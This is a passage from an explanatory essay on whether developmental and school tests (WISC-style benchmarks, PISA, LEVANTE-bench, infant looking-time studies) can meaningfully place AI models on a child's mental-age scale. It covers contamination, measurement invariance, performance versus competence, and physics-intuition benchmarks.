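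No children took KidGym, which is a bigger limitation for comparing AI systems with children. The human scores come from students aged 20 to 25, with at least 30 students for each game and level. They found the games easy, and some attributed their few errors to accidental clicks. A six-year-old might find the hidden diamond task easy or very hard. Without children's scores, a planning score of 30 can't be converted to a mental age or an IQ, and the benchmark shows only that these models scored well below young adults.

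### Can an agent act its age?

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents by age norms to find out whether an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can behave like a child of a given age. This could matter for tutoring programs, because a seven-year-old may not follow one that reasons and talks like an adult. An agent playing a seven-year-old should get a low score on their benchmark, ChildAgentEval, so the results do not straightforwardly measure how able the agent is.

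ChildAgentEval appeared in May 2026 and has ten subtests modeled on the fourth edition of the WISC. They cover language, visual reasoning, working memory and speed. The agent works in a web browser by clicking, typing and moving between pages. The software follows the WISC's procedure, so older "children" start on harder items and a subtest stops after several zero scores in a row.

The researchers first told each agent its age. GPT-5.4 scored 53% of the maximum as a seven-year-old, 49% at ten, 46% at thirteen and 52% at sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, 48%, 44% and 39% at the same ages. A real child's raw score would climb steadily over those years. The agents mostly kept trying to answer correctly, whatever age they were given. Some of the unevenness may also come from the test. Gemini's score on the Comprehension subtest jumped from 12% at seven to 88% at ten, which looks more like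 the effect of a subtest ending early than of simulated development.

Shen and colleagues then gave the agents detailed limits for each age group, drawn from recordings and writings of real children and adolescents. The limits covered vocabulary and reasoning steps, and for younger ages the software could also hide earlier pages or add noise to the agent's memory. Across four age bands from 6–8 to 15–17, GPT-5.4 now scored 41%, 42%, 49% and 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 32% to 45%. The scores of two smaller open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, changed little.

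This shows that externally imposed limits can lower a strong model's scores in roughly the right order. It is weak evidence that the model knows what a seven-year-old is like, since the researchers supplied that knowledge. The limits also worked unevenly. Even when playing a child of six to eight, GPT-5.4 repeated every string of digits correctly.

The results from the plain age prompts are some evidence of ability, because the agents were mostly trying their best. GPT-5.4's raw scores were almost the same in both cases, but they converted to an overall IQ of 131 against seven-year-olds and 103 against sixteen-year-olds. The overall figure at seven combined a working-memory score of 180 with a visual-reasoning score of 70, and an average of two such different scores doesn't describe any ability the agent has. The 180 is also poorly supported, because only about one child in 20 million would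 score that high if scores followed the bell curve, and no sample used for norms could include enough such children.

Shen and colleagues wrote new items because the real ones are protected, but they converted the scores with established norm tables for children, which are valid here only if the new items are as hard as the originals. Giving the test in a browser also makes the scores harder to interpret. On Block Design, where a child copies a pattern with blocks, agents from several companies repeatedly scored exactly 9%. They may be equally bad at the task, or the format or the stopping rule may have halted them all at the same point.

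The language results are easier to trust. GPT-5.4 got full marks on Comprehension when told that it was seven years old, while ConceptNet had done poorly on the same kind of question.

### From eighth-grade science to PISA

School exams allow a comparison with adolescents, which the WPPSI does not. Project Aristo began in 2014 with the goal of answering grade-school science questions. Its main target was New York's eighth-grade Regents science exam, for pupils of about thirteen or fourteen. In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that Aristo scored more than 90% on the eighth-grade Regents exam and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade one. Much of the gain came from language models, which were then new.

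Those scores, including Aristo's 90%, cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Pupils who take the whole examination also have to read diagrams and write answers.

Even a complete school science test leaves a lot out. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) examined the Regents test for fourth-graders. Of its 45 questions that year, 23 were on biology and 13 on physics, and one of the physics questions depended on knowing that black objects get hotter in the sun than white ones. The test may suit a fourth-grade curriculum, but it covers little of the basic physics that a machine would need. Examiners have no reason to ask about things "any fool knows", such as what happens to a cup when someone lets go of it, because a child who passes almost certainly knows them. A machine may pass without knowing them.

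PISA, the best-known examination for adolescents, tests fifteen-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs PISA and began giving its questions to OpenAI's GPT models soon after ChatGPT came out. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, solved 73% of the reading questions and did better than students in reading and science. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that a second GPT version also beat the average student in reading.

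Mathematics was harder for these systems than science. According to an OECD text on the website EdCentral, ChatGPT answered 28% of a set of mathematics tasks in a first test, and GPT answered 46% in March 2023. In science, the figures rose from 65% to 85%. The first test is dated March 2022, probably by mistake, since ChatGPT was not released until that November. If so, the gains took a few months rather than a year.

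By late 2025 models could correctly answer nearly all the questions that need no pictures. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) collected 25 multiple-choice questions, 14 on reading and 11 on mathematics, in official translations into 43 languages, and ran each question five times in each language. With reasoning set to high, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.6% right and GPT-5.1 got 95.7%. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 got 78.9%.

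Nine of the 25 questions come from PISA's two highest levels. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Claude models got 80% of these right and GPT-5.1 about 76%. These averages include runs with little or no reasoning, so they understate what the models can do. Even if every mistake at the high reasoning setting had been on these nine questions, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored about 91% on them and GPT-5.1 about 88%.

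These questions are therefore close to saturated, meaning scores are so near the maximum that the test can hardly tell strong models apart. Contamination may have raised the scores, because the OECD had published the questions years earlier. Sapenov and Savelka also left out every question that needed an image or a written answer. *PISA-Bench* (Haller et al., 2025) tests vision-language models on 122 PISA questions with their images, which is closer to what students face.

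AI models score close to the maximum on only some parts of the Wechsler-style tests. In KidGym, the best models of 2025 sorted items into baskets and remembered objects almost perfectly, and GPT-5.4 scored at or near the top of the scale on ChildAgentEval's language and digit-memory subtests. These models scored far below the maximum on abstract patterns, counting and the harder mazes, though newer models may well do better.

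The average PISA scores against which models are compared have also fallen. The OECD (2026) tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025, and average scores in mathematics and reading across its member countries were the lowest it had ever recorded. Reading scores had fallen by 28 points since 2015, or about a year and a half of learning, so a model whose reading had not changed would have gained that much on the average fifteen-year-old. A claim that a model reads as well as a fifteen-year-old therefore needs to state when the students were tested as well as the date of the model.

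### Placing models on a developmental sequence

Developmental psychologists have tried to rank models by the kind of reasoning they can do instead of by a total score. *Species of Mind* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory in which children's thinking develops through levels. From ages two to six, children learn to handle symbols and mental images. From seven to ten they reason with rules, and from eleven to eighteen they grasp the principles behind the rules, so they can spot a fallacy or design a fair experiment. Some young adults go on to question the standards of proof.

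One study tested ChatGPT 5.0, Gemini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek on 85 items covering logic, mathematics, cause and effect, space and social judgment. ChatGPT scored 90.4%, Gemini 87.9%, Grok about 78% and DeepSeek 66.1%. Fifteen-year-olds scored 45.9%, eighteen-year-olds 56.5% and university students 69.6%. The paper places the models at the level of ages eleven to eighteen on mathematics and logic, and ages two to six on visual and spatial tasks.

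The low placement for spatial ability is hard to reconcile with the scores. ChatGPT scored 75% on the visual and spatial tasks, compared with 58% for fifteen-year-olds and 74% for university students. DeepSeek scored only 25%, so the models differed far too much to be placed at the same level.

The file format of a test can also change how an AI system ranks against children. In another task, the solver has to work out which shape is missing from a grid in which every row and column must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. On the simplest grids, five-year-olds got 46% right and eight-year-olds 87%. ChatGPT scored below both groups, at 25%, when the researchers uploaded the problems as a PDF, and above both, at 100%, when they sent screenshots. Its ability to reason about shapes was presumably the same both times.

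The age ranges of the levels come from the theory, which Demetriou's group built on its earlier research with children. The human scores come from people who took the tests in such research, but the paper gives none for anyone between eight and fifteen. It therefore doesn't directly compare the models with early adolescents, although the level it gives them for mathematics starts at eleven. The researchers also seem to have assigned the levels by judging the overall pattern, without a cut-off score that would let someone else repeat the placement.

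Four models are too few for the statistics the researchers wanted, so they generated 300 artificial "models" by adding random variation to the four real sets of results. This adds no evidence about real models, because the artificial ones are derived from the same four sets of results. The researchers also converted the results into IQ-like scores. Among the real models, ChatGPT scored 119, Gemini 113, Grok 88 and DeepSeek 87, while university students averaged 112. Grok answered more of the test correctly than the students, yet its IQ-like score was 24 points lower, so the converted scores evidently measure something other than success on the test. *Profiles of Mind* (2026), a later preprint on the same four model families, again found strong language and mathematics and weak visual and spatial reasoning.

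*CogLM*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, has a firmer basis for assigning ages to models. They wrote 1,220 questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory and tried the benchmark on 207 people aged 6 to 20. Readers can at least check whether older children score higher before using the scores to give a model an age, because these people answered the same kind of questions as the models.

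## Does a child's test measure the same thing in a machine?

Giving a model an age on the basis of a test score assumes that a right answer means the same from a model as from a child. In the false-belief task with the toy elephant, a child who says that the other person will look in box A seems to understand that people can be wrong about where things are. That conclusion relies on four assumptions:

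1. The child worked out the answer and did not remember it.
2. The child got there by thinking about what the other person believes, and not from some other clue.
3. The child faced the problem the tester had in mind, and nothing in the presentation gave the answer away.
4. Children who pass this task can usually cope with false beliefs in other situations too.

Psychologists have had decades to check assumptions like these in children. Each of them can fail in a machine.

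### How a right answer can mislead

The simplest problem is contamination. Psychologists have described the classic childhood tests in many papers and textbooks, so a language model's training data probably covers most of them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, that a model may not need to have seen the exact question. It can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, which Mitchell calls approximate retrieval. Secret test items stay out of the training data, but secrecy does little to prevent approximate retrieval. It works better to change the items so that the correct answer changes, as researchers have done with false-belief stories.

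A model can also use a clue that the tester overlooked. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, another of Mitchell's articles, describes a system that was good at spotting skin cancer in photographs. One of its cues was whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumors were less likely to have one.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are simpler than Chollet's ARC but use the same core knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models normally get the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each color. Of three 2025 models tested this way at a medium reasoning setting, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, Gemini 2.5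 Pro 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 60%. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, solved 73%.

The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the color's number, and remove the first two. This fits the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong result on the new grid. Mitchell, who took part in the study, writes that when the models got a grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Most of the models' correct grids therefore did reflect the intended idea, but judging the models by their scores alone would overstate how often they found it. A model may not have used the rule it stated, though the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

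Changing how a task is presented can change what it tests. Psychologists usually give children false-belief tasks as picture books, but most studies of language models use only text, as Tan and colleagues note. A text version has to state that one character leaves the room before the toy moves, so the model doesn't have to infer this from pictures. On ConceptARC, o3's score fell from 77% to 6% when it got pictures instead of numbers, or to 29% if it could write and run code to analyze the image.

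Converting picture puzzles to text can help machines but hinder people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models matrix puzzles in both forms, and the models did better with text. People got 43% to 44% right with text and 81% with pictures, but the picture figure comes from an earlier study and only nine people took each text version. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which even reordering the multiple-choice answers could change their scores.

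Some tests work only because of limits that people have and machines lack. In another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not waste moves on boxes that can't hold one. For people, the hard part is remembering which boxes they have opened. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves. The models always got the record because they keep nothing from one turn to the next without it. The researchers reasonably argue that the test still measures how well a model uses information to reach a goal, but it no longer measures how much a model can remember. Even with the record, several models scored near zero on the hardest picture version, while people with the same help did not.

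The same difference probably explains why GPT-5.4 scored 180 on working memory when Shen and colleagues compared it with seven-year-olds. A child who repeats a string of digits has to remember them, whereas a language model still has them in its input.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists meet similar problems when they compare groups of people, for example speakers of two languages. They therefore check for measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

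F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, y is a level of that ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. If the condition holds, a tester who already knows a test taker's ability can't predict the score any better by finding out whether the test taker is a child or a machine.

Suppose a test of ten counting questions and ten fraction questions doesn't measure the same thing in a machine as in a child. The chance of a right answer follows the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, so it depends only on the gap between ability θ and the question's difficulty δ.

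Suppose a test has ten counting questions and ten fraction questions, and a child taking it has an ability θ of 0. Counting questions are easy for children, with a difficulty δ of −2, so the child's chance of getting one right is e² / (1 + e²), or about 88%. Fraction questions have a difficulty of 2, which makes the chance about 12%. The child's expected score is 8.8 + 1.2 = 10. If a machine has the same ability but the two difficulties are swapped, so that counting is hard and fractions are easy, its expected score is also 10. The two expected scores would differ if the test had a different mix of counting and fraction questions.

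| Questions on the test | Child's expected score | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 counting, 10 fractions | 10 | 10 |
| 15 counting, 5 fractions | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 counting, 15 fractions | 6.2 | 13.8 |

The mix of questions matters much less when comparing children, because a child with higher ability has a better chance on both kinds of question and will tend to score higher on all three tests. When comparing the child with the machine, the test writer's choice of mix determines which scores higher, so the equal scores on the first test do not show equal ability.

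Testers can find items that work differently in two groups by estimating each item's difficulty separately in each group. If there are only a few, they can drop them and keep the rest. With language models there may be many, even when only the language of the question changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average, 48% of the items in a mathematics benchmark differed significantly in difficulty for models between English and another language. The figure was 32% for MMLU, a benchmark of examination questions.

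Sühr and colleagues checked invariance between people and a model on a personality questionnaire for adults. One item asks how far the person is "inventive" and "finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. The strength of the link between answers to this item and the trait, called the loading, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

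This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 470 people had different personalities, whereas 100 runs of one model may differ mostly by chance, and such differences would not reflect any trait. The researchers report also finding no invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as by telling the model to play different people. Still, a test across many separate models would be closer to what psychologists do with people.

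### What LEVANTE-bench found

LEVANTE-bench offers more direct evidence because it has data from many children on the same items. Of the 1,547 children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany, and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. Together they gave 309,108 answers. The samples and conditions differed too much between countries to compare the children's ability, so the results are not national norms.

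| Task | What the child does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | answers questions on numbers, arithmetic and fractions | 4 |
| Vocabulary | matches a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Theory of mind | answers questions about the people in a story | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | picks the missing piece of a pattern | 4 |
| Mental rotation | picks the turned shape over its mirror image | 2 |

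Tan and colleagues estimated most of the children's abilities with the Rasch model, adding a minimum chance of success to account for guessing. Under the usual formula, a child whose ability is two units below the difficulty of a four-option question has a 34% chance of getting it right (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12), rather than the 12% predicted by the Rasch model alone. Mental rotation needed a slightly more complex model, in which items can also differ in how well they separate strong children from weak ones.

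The study appeared in June 2026 and covered 22 models. Nineteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest had 38 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other three were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All of these are weaker than the best models of December 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about a year old when the study came out.

The tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for larger models too, though the match was weaker than between two random halves of the children. The gap came mainly from the models' high vocabulary scores and very low mental rotation scores.

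Within a task, the items that were hard for models matched those that were hard for children much less closely. Among the theory-of-mind items, for example, questions about what was actually true, about emotions and about false beliefs differed in difficulty for children but were about equally hard for models. If false-belief questions are no harder for a model than questions about plain facts in the story, the model may not be doing the extra reasoning that makes them harder for a child, or it may be good enough at all three kinds.

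Agreement can be better on other tests. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews research in which language models stand in for students. Depending on the subject and the test, the models can reproduce much of the order of questions from easiest to hardest, but they often get the overall level of difficulty wrong. On 1,031 items from a national examination in Brazil, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were.

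In LEVANTE-bench, larger models' errors resembled those of more able children on only some tasks. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, how closely a model matched the children's answers depended mostly on the particular model, and its answers were usually about as close to those of weaker children as to those of stronger ones. A general claim such as "this model makes the mistakes of a seven-year-old" would therefore be wrong for at least some tasks.

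Every model scored near chance (50%) on mental rotation. The researchers gave some of the smaller models hints about mirror images and instructions to reason step by step, but no prompt reliably beat guessing once they controlled for the position of the answers. Three models with special training in spatial reasoning each scored 59%, the score a model could get by favoring one position. On that evidence, their scores came from this shortcut and don't measure mental rotation.

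Two features of the method could have distorted the other results. First, the test items are public, so some models may have trained on them. Tan and colleagues do not see this as critical because their main results are not about total scores, but memorized items would also look easier for a model and so change the pattern of difficulty. Second, one small model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% in preliminary tests, depending on how the instructions were worded. The researchers gave every model the same simple prompt, which is fair between models but may not produce each model's best performance.

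### When a failure says little about ability

A wrong answer can mislead as much as a right one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that when a machine fails a test, researchers should ask, as psychologists do with infants, whether something unrelated to the ability being tested got in the way. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in a puppet show, they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall but lack the motor control to hold on to a toy, so their performance understates their competence.

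Firestone offers three ways to make comparisons fairer, with examples from programs that label images:

- **Limit machines like humans.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, too small for people to see, can make a program label it a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes had to be larger to fool it, and people who glimpsed the altered picture also tended to see a dog.
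- **Limit humans like machines.** Programs confidently labeled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each its own version of the task.** People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Programs declined gradually on the same pieces, but they showed the same sudden drop when researchers selected the pieces for the program instead of for people.

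In all three cases, a difference that seemed deep turned out to be at least partly superficial, and the fairer test favored the machine. But Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. None of these adjustments seemed able to explain that failure, so those networks probably lacked the ability. The networks are far older than today's vision-language models.

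The ConceptARC results fit Firestone's argument well. When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, they often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstated the models' grasp of abstract rules when the puzzles were text and understated it when they were pictures.

Whether such a problem excuses a failure depends on the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Misjudging the size of a grid is a side issue in a test of abstract rules but central to a test of vision. In mental rotation, seeing the shape correctly is part of the task, so poor vision doesn't excuse a model that fails. The LEVANTE researchers also tried several kinds of help without success, which makes a real lack of ability more likely. However, they tried these only on smaller models and shrank every image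 to 512 by 512 pixels, so it is less certain that GPT 5.3 lacks the ability.

The risk of Firestone's approach is that a defender of a machine can always suggest one more obstacle to explain a failure. Once testers have removed the obstacles they have good reason to suspect, a failure should count as evidence that the machine lacks the ability. For example, chimpanzees can't speak, so researchers removed that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee named Nim sign language, and he still did not learn its grammar.

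Children's scores need the same careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because of the wording of the question. It also notes that people often get instructions and practice rounds when models get neither. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring a machine against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Testing real children on the same items avoids this error, and LEVANTE-bench does so but KidGym does not.

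### Borrowing controls from infant and animal research

Babies and animals can't explain how they solved a problem, so the people who study them have had to become good at ruling out other explanations. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow their methods. The essay gives six pieces of advice:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in a machine.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
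3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Try to find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that go against the hypothesis.

The best-known control experiment of this kind involved Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping.

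In a more recent case, a 2007 study showed infants a wooden circle with eyes trying to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the infants then reached for the helpful triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another team noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When the team made it bounce in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first researchers objected that the new version had made the circle's goal less clear. In 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

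This case shows that an infant experiment must be valid for children before it can be a valid test for machines. A developer could have built a system that preferred the triangle and announced that it matched a six-month-old, even though it isn't clear that six-month-olds have that preference.

The debate also took 17 years, and a model can be out of date within months. Testers can reduce this problem by preparing the controls in advance and running them on every new model, which takes little extra work. They can also test a model on hundreds of variations of the same scene, which would tire a baby. Mitchell's own studies do this, for instance by altering the alphabet in analogy puzzles. *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, makes a similar case from research on animals.

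### Can one test stand for many?

Even a test that passes these checks covers only one task. With children, testers can often generalize from that task because older children are better at almost everything, and people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests. This is why a short test can be informative about a child, and why one mental age can roughly summarize the child's abilities.

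Machines' abilities are more uneven than children's. AI systems proved famous theorems in 2026, while the models tested in KidVis and BabyVision failed visual puzzles that young children solve. Those were mostly older models, but GPT 6 Astra also failed the question about books on a library shelf. A system that does mathematics like a professor but follows lines like a toddler has no meaningful overall mental age. Averaging the two might give twelve, but the system would not perform like a twelve-year-old at either task.

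Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. They argue that goals and situations vary endlessly and that there is no neutral way to weight them, so two equally sensible scales could rank the same systems differently. They conclude that a high IQ score does not show that a machine has broad abilities, and that one absurd mistake does not show that it lacks them, since people fall for optical illusions without being stupid.

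Their argument is strongest for comparisons between very different kinds of mind. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence that people's scores on different tests correlate. But their argument doesn't depend on that view. It needs only the point that such tests correlate with wider ability "in one species".

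The best reply is that benchmark scores also correlate across AI models. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across eight benchmarks, every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was 66% across 591 models. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor among 156 models, and it correlated with the models' scores on the team's own neuropsychological tests. If models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, perhaps one test can stand for many.

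This reply is partly right, since a developer choosing between two models can learn a lot from a few good benchmarks. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because older children have larger feet and know more words. Similarly, later models are better at nearly everything, and they are often larger too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the main factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

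When Krakauer looked at shorter periods, the single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among four models from September 2024 on. This might mean that models are becoming more specialized, though four models are too few to show it. The main benchmarks in the analysis cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, but nothing like mental rotation. If every model is guessing on mental rotation, those scores would be unlikely to correlate with the others anyway.

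More importantly, even if models' scores on different tests were correlated, that would not put models on the same scale as children. Suppose that six-year-olds average 50 on a vocabulary test and 55 on mental rotation, and that ten-year-olds average 80 and 85. A weaker model gets 80 and 50, and a stronger one gets 95 and 65. In both groups, those who know more words are also better at rotation. But a vocabulary score of 80 goes with a rotation score of 85 in children and 50 in models. The weaker model therefore has a mental age of ten on vocabulary and under six on rotation.

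The correlations may also have different causes in people and in models. Some psychologists attribute them in people to a single underlying capacity. Others think that abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child learn mathematics. Models could show the same correlations because they all train on much the same text. A mental age on one named test is still a clear way to report a model's score, but it may not predict the model's score on another test.

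### Should AI take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues want to stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They argue that a psychological test is built for a certain population and that its scores may lose their meaning outside that population. Even among people, nobody would give the SAT, an American college admission test, to small children.

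They also reject correlation with other AI benchmarks as proof that a new benchmark measures intelligence. If the older benchmarks do not measure intelligence, a correlation with them is evidence against the new one. The common factor might just be the computing power used in training.

Sühr and colleagues are right to object to claims such as "this model has an IQ of 130", which treat the score as a measure of the same trait in both people and machines. Their slogan goes too far if it means that machines should never take human tests. Someone who wants to know whether a robot can pack a suitcase as well as a ten-year-old has to give both a suitcase to pack. That comparison needs the same task and fair conditions, but not a theory of what intelligence is in a robot. Sühr and colleagues also accept that comparing people and models on human tests can offer useful insights, and that benchmarks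 are good for ranking models.

Tests designed for AI would also need norms, which require a representative sample of some population. This problem has largely been solved for children's tests, but it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variations on a few originals, and the strongest systems change every few months. Sühr and colleagues list this as an open problem.

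## Can AI systems see and understand physical scenes as young children do?

At the start of 2026, simple picture puzzles were one of the clearest weaknesses of AI systems. By the summer, the best models were solving most of them with the help of code. Progress on physical events is harder to judge. In mid-2025, most models were little better than chance at telling whether a video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Babies seem to notice such things in their first year.

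### How babies show what they expect

Many tests of physical understanding start from core knowledge. Babies seem to expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path, and not to pass through other solid objects. They seem to have a rough sense of number, to use the shape of their surroundings to find their way, and to expect people to act for a reason. Spelke, whose experiment inspired McCarthy's robot baby, holds that people are born with this knowledge. Other psychologists think babies learn at least some of it by watching the world.

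Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one. A baby who looks longer at the impossible event has presumably noticed that something is wrong.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Once the babies were bored, the researchers put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the impossible event, the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, as though they knew the hidden box was still there. In a control experiment, the box stood beside the screen, out of its path, and the babies did not look longer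 at the full swing.

Looking time is still an indirect measure. Critics pointed out that the impossible event repeated the full swing the babies had already seen, and that babies who are not yet fully bored with something may prefer it to something new.

### Turning looking time into a machine score

A program doesn't get bored, so researchers need another sign of surprise. If the program predicts what comes next in a video, they can compare its predictions with what actually happens:

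S = Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²

Here x_t is the real frame at time t, x̂_t is the frame the program predicted, and S adds up the squared differences over the whole video. The program passes a pair of videos if S is larger for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50% on average. Researchers can ask a vision-language model directly whether the video shows something possible, but babies are never asked that question.

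A program might also pick out the impossible videos because they look odd in some other way. IntPhys, an early benchmark of this kind, guards against this by making four videos from the same material. In one, an object is present before and after a screen hides it. In another, there is no object at either time. Swapping the endings of these two videos produces the impossible ones, in which the object vanishes or appears from nowhere. Each beginning and each ending occurs once in a possible video and once in an impossible one, so a program cannot identify the impossible videos from any single frame.

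DARPA's Machine Common Sense program, announced in 2018, had two strands. The first aimed at the common sense that children have by 18 months about objects, agents and places, and the second dealt with common-sense questions in text. For the first strand, evaluators showed systems videos of possible and impossible events and had them find and fetch things in simulated rooms. Fetching is a useful addition because a system has to act on its expectations, for example by looking behind a barrier for an object that went there.

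### Expectations about agents

DARPA's program also supported two benchmarks on what babies expect of agents. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, simple shapes move around a space seen from above. For example, a shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the same object in its new position or to the other object, which is now in the old position. Someone who thinks the shape wants the first object should be more surprised when it goes to the other one.

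In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave the benchmark to both 11-month-olds and neural networks. The infants expected the shapes to seek objects rather than places, and to take efficient routes. The networks failed to match them. This comparison is much stronger than most because the infants and the networks took the same test.

In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already reported far better results with a different kind of program, which assumes that agents have goals and infers from their actions what they probably want. It achieved near-perfect accuracy on most of the benchmark's tasks, which shows that those assumptions are enough to pass. But the program doesn't meet McCarthy's condition for an "honest" robot baby, because its designers supplied much of the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test.

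TNW's *A new 'common sense' test for AI could lead to smarter machines* (2022) describes AGENT, a test by researchers at IBM, MIT and Harvard that uses 3D animations. A model first watches one or more videos of how an agent normally behaves, then rates how surprising the agent's behavior is in a new setting. For example, if the agent has been jumping over a wall to reach its goal, it should walk straight there once the wall is gone, and the model should rate a pointless jump as surprising. To check their labels, the researchers asked people to rate the videos, and people found the ones labeled "surprising" more surprising.

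When a program with built-in planning beats one without it, this shows that building it in helps, but another system might learn the same thing from experience. TNW, in an article with content provided by IBM, therefore goes too far in concluding that a model "must have built-in representations of how humans plan" to show common sense.

### Learning physics from video

There is some evidence that a system can learn about physical events without built-in knowledge. In February 2025, researchers at Meta reported that their model V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys. V-JEPA's designers gave it no rules about objects. It learns from ordinary videos with parts removed, by predicting an abstract description of each missing part instead of every pixel. Models that predicted pixels did much worse, as did language models that took video as input.

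The original IntPhys scenes were simple, however. In June 2025 Meta researchers published IntPhys 2, with over a thousand videos of more realistic scenes. It tests four principles:

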